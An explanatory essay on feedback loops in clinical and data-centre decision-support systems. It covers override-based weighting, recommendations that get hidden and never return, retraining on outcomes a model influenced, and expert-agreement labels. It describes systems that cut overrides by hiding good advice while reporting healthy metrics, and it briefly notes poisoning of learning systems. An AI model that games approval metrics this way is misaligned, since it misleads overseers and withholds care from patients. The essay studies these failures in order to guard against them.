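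Some of the 15 acceptances may also mean very little. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician early in her career who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. If seven of the 15 came from clinicians like her, each with a capability of 0.2, the tally at a base weight of 0.1 would be 10.1 for the drug and 10.5 against it.

### Estimating capability and correctness from the same data

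The capability scores have to come from somewhere, and Singh and colleagues estimate them from the same responses that they use to judge the recommendations. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the scores of the recommendations fixed, and measure how well they predict each clinician's choices. A clinician whose choices match the predictions gets a high capability score.
2. Hold the capability scores fixed, and use the weighted responses to estimate the scores of the recommendations again.

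This works if the recommendation scores start out roughly right. If they start out wrong, clinicians can earn high capability scores by agreeing with the error. Suppose the system begins by counting all 50 responses equally, as Singh and colleagues propose for the first four to eight weeks, and so ranks referral first. The 35 clinicians who refer patients then match the prediction, and the 15 who prescribe the drug don't. If the next update gave the 35 a capability of 0.9 and the 15 a capability of 0.2, referral would outscore the drug 35 to 4.5 at a base weight of 0.1. Each further round would reinforce the error, and the system would give its most capable clinicians the lowest capability scores.

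Two features of the method make this less likely. Clinicians' initial capability scores come from their credentials, specialty and years of experience, and each score covers a whole area, such as heart-failure medication, so one recommendation wouldn't decide it. But experienced clinicians can share a bad habit, perhaps from the same training. Giving them more weight would then teach the system that habit faster than equal weighting would, which Singh and colleagues call *amplification bias*.

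To avoid this circularity, they test the finished model against patient outcomes in cases it wasn't trained on. If the actions it ranks highest are associated with worse outcomes, they reject the model and start again with firmer assumptions about who is capable. A hospital admission doesn't depend on the system's estimate of anyone's skill, so it can expose an error that clinicians share.

The test is reliable only if the comparison is fair. If clinicians refer their sickest patients, referral will look harmful even when it helps. Singh and colleagues also warn that the data record hospital admissions and deaths much better than a slow decline at home, the kind of harm their system is supposed to prevent.

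A hospital could learn a good deal from a table of override rates by experience, which is simpler than the full method. In another of Singh and colleagues' hypothetical examples, experienced doctors override the drug recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and new nurse practitioners 80%. The table would show this pattern, which would suggest a need for training and support. Neither the table nor the full method would help if all the clinicians were equally inexperienced.

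### Advice that nobody sees any more

When a system wrongly shows a recommendation, clinicians keep overriding it, and those overrides can correct the system. But if the system wrongly hides a recommendation, the error can last indefinitely, because the clinicians who would have accepted it never see it and so can't respond.

The data-centre system that Gaikwad and Doke describe shows how easily this could happen. Each override lowers a recommendation's score, and the system hides the recommendation if its score falls too low. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.7, two overrides in a row are always enough, since even a perfect score would fall from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64. If operators approve a recommendation 90% of the time and their overrides come at random, they will override it twice in a row within 110 showings on average, and the system will then hide it.

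The recommendation might come back, because the system sometimes tries a lower threshold. But it does so less often as it settles on a higher one, and it has no thresholds below 0.5. If the score falls below 0.5, the recommendation can't reappear without some other change, such as retraining.

Gaikwad and Doke offer a proof that the scores settle at the right level, but they assume that the system gets feedback at every step. That assumption fails once the system hides a recommendation. Even with constant feedback, the scores would be right only if the operators' judgments were right. Gaikwad and Doke acknowledge that unreliable feedback could reinforce errors, but they assume that operators in large data centres are trustworthy because engineers investigate failures there.

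Singh and colleagues list the loss of self-correction among the problems their method doesn't solve. They imagine an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override advice to refer, so the system gives it less often. Some patients who needed a cardiologist get worse, but nothing in their records connects this to the missing advice. The override rate is low and the capability scores are stable, so by the usual measures the system appears to be working well.

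### Why silence earns a good score

The problem gets worse if the system chooses its threshold to avoid overrides. Suppose a system could make 200 recommendations in a month, and operators would approve the good ones and override the bad ones. The last column adds three units for each good recommendation and subtracts one for each bad one.

| Threshold | Recommendations shown | Overrides | Approval rate | Good recommendations hidden | Net benefit |
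|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 67 | 66.5% | 0 | 332 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 17 | 83% | 50 | 232 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 95% | 114 | 56 |
| Show nothing | 0 | 0 | None | 133 | 0 |

The best threshold here is 0.5, although it has the most overrides and the lowest approval rate. A system that minimised overrides would show no recommendations, and one that maximised the approval rate would set the threshold at 0.9 and hide 114 of the 133 good recommendations. Gaikwad and Doke's system didn't settle on the setting that showed the fewest recommendations in their simulation, but counting approvals and overrides doesn't prevent it from doing so.

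Gaikwad and Doke's figures from live use show why a separate measure is necessary. Over 12 months, operators overrode the system 16 times, less than 1% of its recommendations. The system also predicted 88% of the episodes in which network traffic became unbalanced. The 12% it missed couldn't have led to any overrides, and the researchers could count them only by comparing the predictions with what happened on the network.

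### Models retrained on outcomes they influenced

Learning from outcomes instead of clicks can also entrench errors, because a model can change the outcomes it later learns from. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Their model predicted which patients would die. They assumed that if it wrongly predicted a death and the doctor believed it, the patient would get palliative care instead of treatment and would die, so the prediction would be recorded as correct.

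Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, of whom 100 will die whatever the doctors do. The model predicts death for 80 of those 100 and, wrongly, for 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of its 260 predictions of death (31%) are right. If doctors believe every prediction, all 260 patients die and the model appears to have been right every time. Engineers who retrain it on these records teach it to predict death for more patients like the 180 it was wrong about.

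When doctors in the simulation trusted the model completely, the share of survivors whom it wrongly predicted would die kept rising with each update. In one test, the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, stayed stable. It measures how well a model ranks patients who die above those who survive, so it can stay the same while the model's cut-off moves and it predicts death for many more people. In another test, a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did better than one updated every year on data that its own predictions had influenced, although updating helped when the data was free of that influence.

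Overrides limit the damage. If the doctors in the example ignored half of the 180 wrong predictions, 90 of those patients would survive, and the records would show 90 errors. Adam and colleagues likewise found that the model got worse more slowly when doctors trusted it less. An organisation that discourages overrides to improve compliance could therefore remove the evidence its model needs to learn from.

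Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied which engineering choices make the problem worse. They assumed the worst case, in which every wrong prediction of death came true.

- The usual way of choosing a threshold, which maximises accuracy on the first day, gave a false-positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a rate of 9% led to better performance over the following years.
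- Frequent updates did more harm when engineers discarded old data. When they kept the original records, the frequency of updates made little difference.
- Complex models deteriorated faster than simple ones when false positives were common, because they could fit the false labels more closely.
- Software that tried to pick out the false labels did poorly. On a set of credit data, none of the methods did better than chance.

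The most effective repair in both papers was to exclude from the retraining data every case in which the model had predicted death. This removed the false labels, but also every case that could have confirmed a correct prediction.

The 2022 paper also points out that a silent trial can't detect this problem, because predictions that doctors don't see can't affect what happens to patients. A model could therefore pass the trial and start corrupting its own data the day it goes live.

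#### When a good prediction prevents the outcome

A model's correct predictions can also make later training data misleading, because people act on them and change the outcomes. Suppose 100 patients each have a 50% risk of a heart attack without treatment. A model flags them, doctors treat them, and only 20 have a heart attack. A new model that learns from these records without accounting for the treatment will put the risk for such patients at 20%. If doctors then decide that 20% is too low to treat, about 50 of the next 100 such patients will have heart attacks.

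*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that replacing a score that already guides treatment leads to wrong risk estimates. Hospitals can have this problem even if they never update a model, because one model can change the records that another learns from. HealthITAnalytics' *Predictive Models May Negatively Impact the Performance of Future Tools* describes a simulation, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, in which care based on a model's predictions changed the health records used to train later models.

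These studies are simulations, so they show what could happen rather than how often it does. The 2022 paper's worst-case assumption is especially harsh, since few doctors would withdraw treatment solely because of a score. The evidence would be stronger if a hospital compared a live model's updates with those of a copy that learned only from patients whose doctors hadn't seen the live model's predictions.

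*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) considers medical systems that keep learning after their release. It cites a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because of a misleading pattern in its training data. The paper argues that a system that keeps learning could pick up an error like this after it has passed its tests, or suddenly lose something it had learned. It also warns that a saboteur who feeds false data to a learning system can affect every later patient, whereas an attack on a fixed system can change only individual outputs. The paper is an ethical argument and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

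### Using expert agreement to choose labels

If neither clicks nor outcomes are reliable, a system could learn from experts only where they agree. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) tested this with data from a child maltreatment hotline, where workers decide which calls a social worker should investigate. Tools for such hotlines often learn to predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. But a child can be at risk and need help without needing to leave home, and a model that learns only from removals can miss such cases.

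Usually only one worker had assessed each call, so the researchers couldn't measure agreement directly. They estimated it in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the workers' past decisions from the details of each call.
2. Select the calls for which it predicts one decision with high confidence, such as 95%.
3. Slightly increase the weight of one worker's past decisions, see how far the prediction moves, and repeat this for every worker. If one or two people have most of the influence, leave the call out, because the apparent agreement may be one person's habit.
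4. Use the workers' decision as the label for the calls that remain, and the recorded outcome for all the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found calls that workers treated as high-risk but a model trained on removals did not score as high-risk. Their method made predictions for these calls significantly more precise.

It would also have avoided the mistake in the heart-failure example. When 35 of 50 clinicians override a recommendation, 70% agree, which is below the 95% threshold, so the system would use patients' outcomes instead. But if 49 of the 50 overrode it because they lacked the skill to prescribe the drug, their agreement would exceed the threshold, and the system would learn to recommend referral.

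The method assumes that experts who agree are right, but De-Arteaga and colleagues say the data can't confirm this. Experts can share a false belief or a prejudice. The researchers suggest checking whether the decisions experts agree on treat demographic groups differently. They don't consider this check conclusive, and they want people who know the field to decide whether to trust the agreement.

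That judgement is hardest to check where the method is most useful. If workers always screen out a certain kind of call, nobody investigates those calls, so there are no outcomes. The workers' agreement may then be all that a model can learn from, and it is also the only evidence for judging the workers.

Agreement among workers is weaker evidence that a tool's advice is right if they all saw the advice before deciding. If 48 of 50 workers follow a recommendation, they may have reached the same view independently, or they may have deferred to the tool. Decisions made before the tool was introduced avoid this problem, but they become outdated.

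### Safeguards and their limits

A system that wrongly hides a recommendation can recover if it still shows the recommendation occasionally. Singh and colleagues propose doing this and checking the results against separate cases. But clinicians' responses alone don't show why they override the advice. If the heart-failure system showed the hidden advice to 50 clinicians like the original ones, about 35 would override it again, and the system would have the same misleading evidence. The test would be more informative if some clinicians, chosen at random, also got the help with the drug that Singh and colleagues describe, including a note that the patient's kidney function and potassium are within the safe range and a schedule for the next blood test. If overrides fell sharply among clinicians who got this help, lack of skill or confidence was probably causing many of them.

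Showing muted advice only occasionally can also miss advice that is rarely needed but important. If the Leuven hospital had muted its blood-thinner alert, and about 1.1% of the muted warnings concerned real overlaps, a random sample of 100 shown later would have had about a one in three chance of including no real overlap. The hospital would have needed to show about 280 for a 95% chance of including at least one.

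Adam and colleagues (2020) argue that clinics wouldn't accept randomised decisions because doctors could lose trust in a model that treated two similar patients differently. This is a serious objection to randomising treatment, but a weaker one to showing a doctor an extra suggestion that she can reject, especially if she can see on the screen why it is there.

The 2022 paper instead suggests that, for a random fraction of patients, hospitals ask doctors for their opinion just before they see the model's prediction and again just after. If a doctor expected a patient to survive and changed her mind on seeing the prediction, engineers would know that the model had influenced her. When retraining the model, they could then leave out cases where its predictions seemed unreliable. This takes doctors' time, but it records their judgement before the model has affected it, which an override log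 can't do.

Held-out cases, which engineers use for testing but not for training, can catch an update that makes a model worse. They are most useful if their labels come from before the model's release or from experts who haven't seen its output. A random selection of recent cases would contain the same corrupted labels as the training data, so a bad update would pass. Old cases become less useful as treatments change, so the hospital would have to keep adding new ones that experts had judged independently. The set also needs cases in which the hidden advice was right, because otherwise a model could pass without ever giving it.

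An outcome check can fail in a similar way. In the intensive-care example, all 260 patients whose deaths the model predicted did die, so comparing predictions with deaths would have shown no error. To find the error, someone would have to compare those patients with similar ones whose doctors had ignored the prediction and continued treatment. Overrides create that comparison group, though doctors may have chosen to treat the patients who looked strongest.

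None of these papers tests whether human sign-off on each update would prevent such errors. Evidence from coding agents suggests that people who must approve every small change soon stop reading them, and a system that updates its scores after each click would need constant approval. Singh and colleagues propose retraining their recommendation model monthly, so a reviewer would see 12 updates a year. That seems manageable, since Claude Code's users rejected whole plans far more often than single commands.

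Besides overall accuracy, the reviewer would need to know which recommendations a system has stopped making and whether it has shifted towards simpler actions, both of which Singh and colleagues recommend tracking. A useful report on the heart-failure system would state that the system had stopped recommending the drug, how many patients met the guidelines for it, and how override rates differed between experienced and new clinicians. A cardiologist could then reject the update, even though it would have reduced overrides.
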